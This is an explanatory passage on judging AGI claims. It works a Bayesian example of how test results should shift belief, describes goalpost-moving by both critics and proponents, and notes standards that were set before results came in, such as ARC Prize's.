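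A judge can reasonably give a test result less weight after learning that narrow systems pass the test more easily than expected. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is general, and expects 90% of general systems but only 10% of narrow ones to pass a certain test. If the system passes, the chance that it is general rises to 50%. If the judge then learns that half of all narrow systems can pass by using shortcuts, the chance falls to about 17%. Lowering the estimate without such information, simply because the system had passed, would be moving the goalposts.

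People who claim that AGI has arrived can change the standard too, by lowering it. Krakauer notes that the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* credited GPT-4 with a form of general intelligence, and GPT-4 later scored 27% on the list by Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI's charter sets a much stricter standard than Brockman did when he told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

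A judge can check whether either side set its standard before seeing the results. ARC Prize did, saying when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. So did Forrester, though its standard was low. Other critics don't rely on a test. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper from October, argues that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modelling a kind of system that mathematics can't adequately model. Its position hasn't changed, but no benchmark score could count against it, so it gives a judge no way to tell a model close to human level from one far below it.
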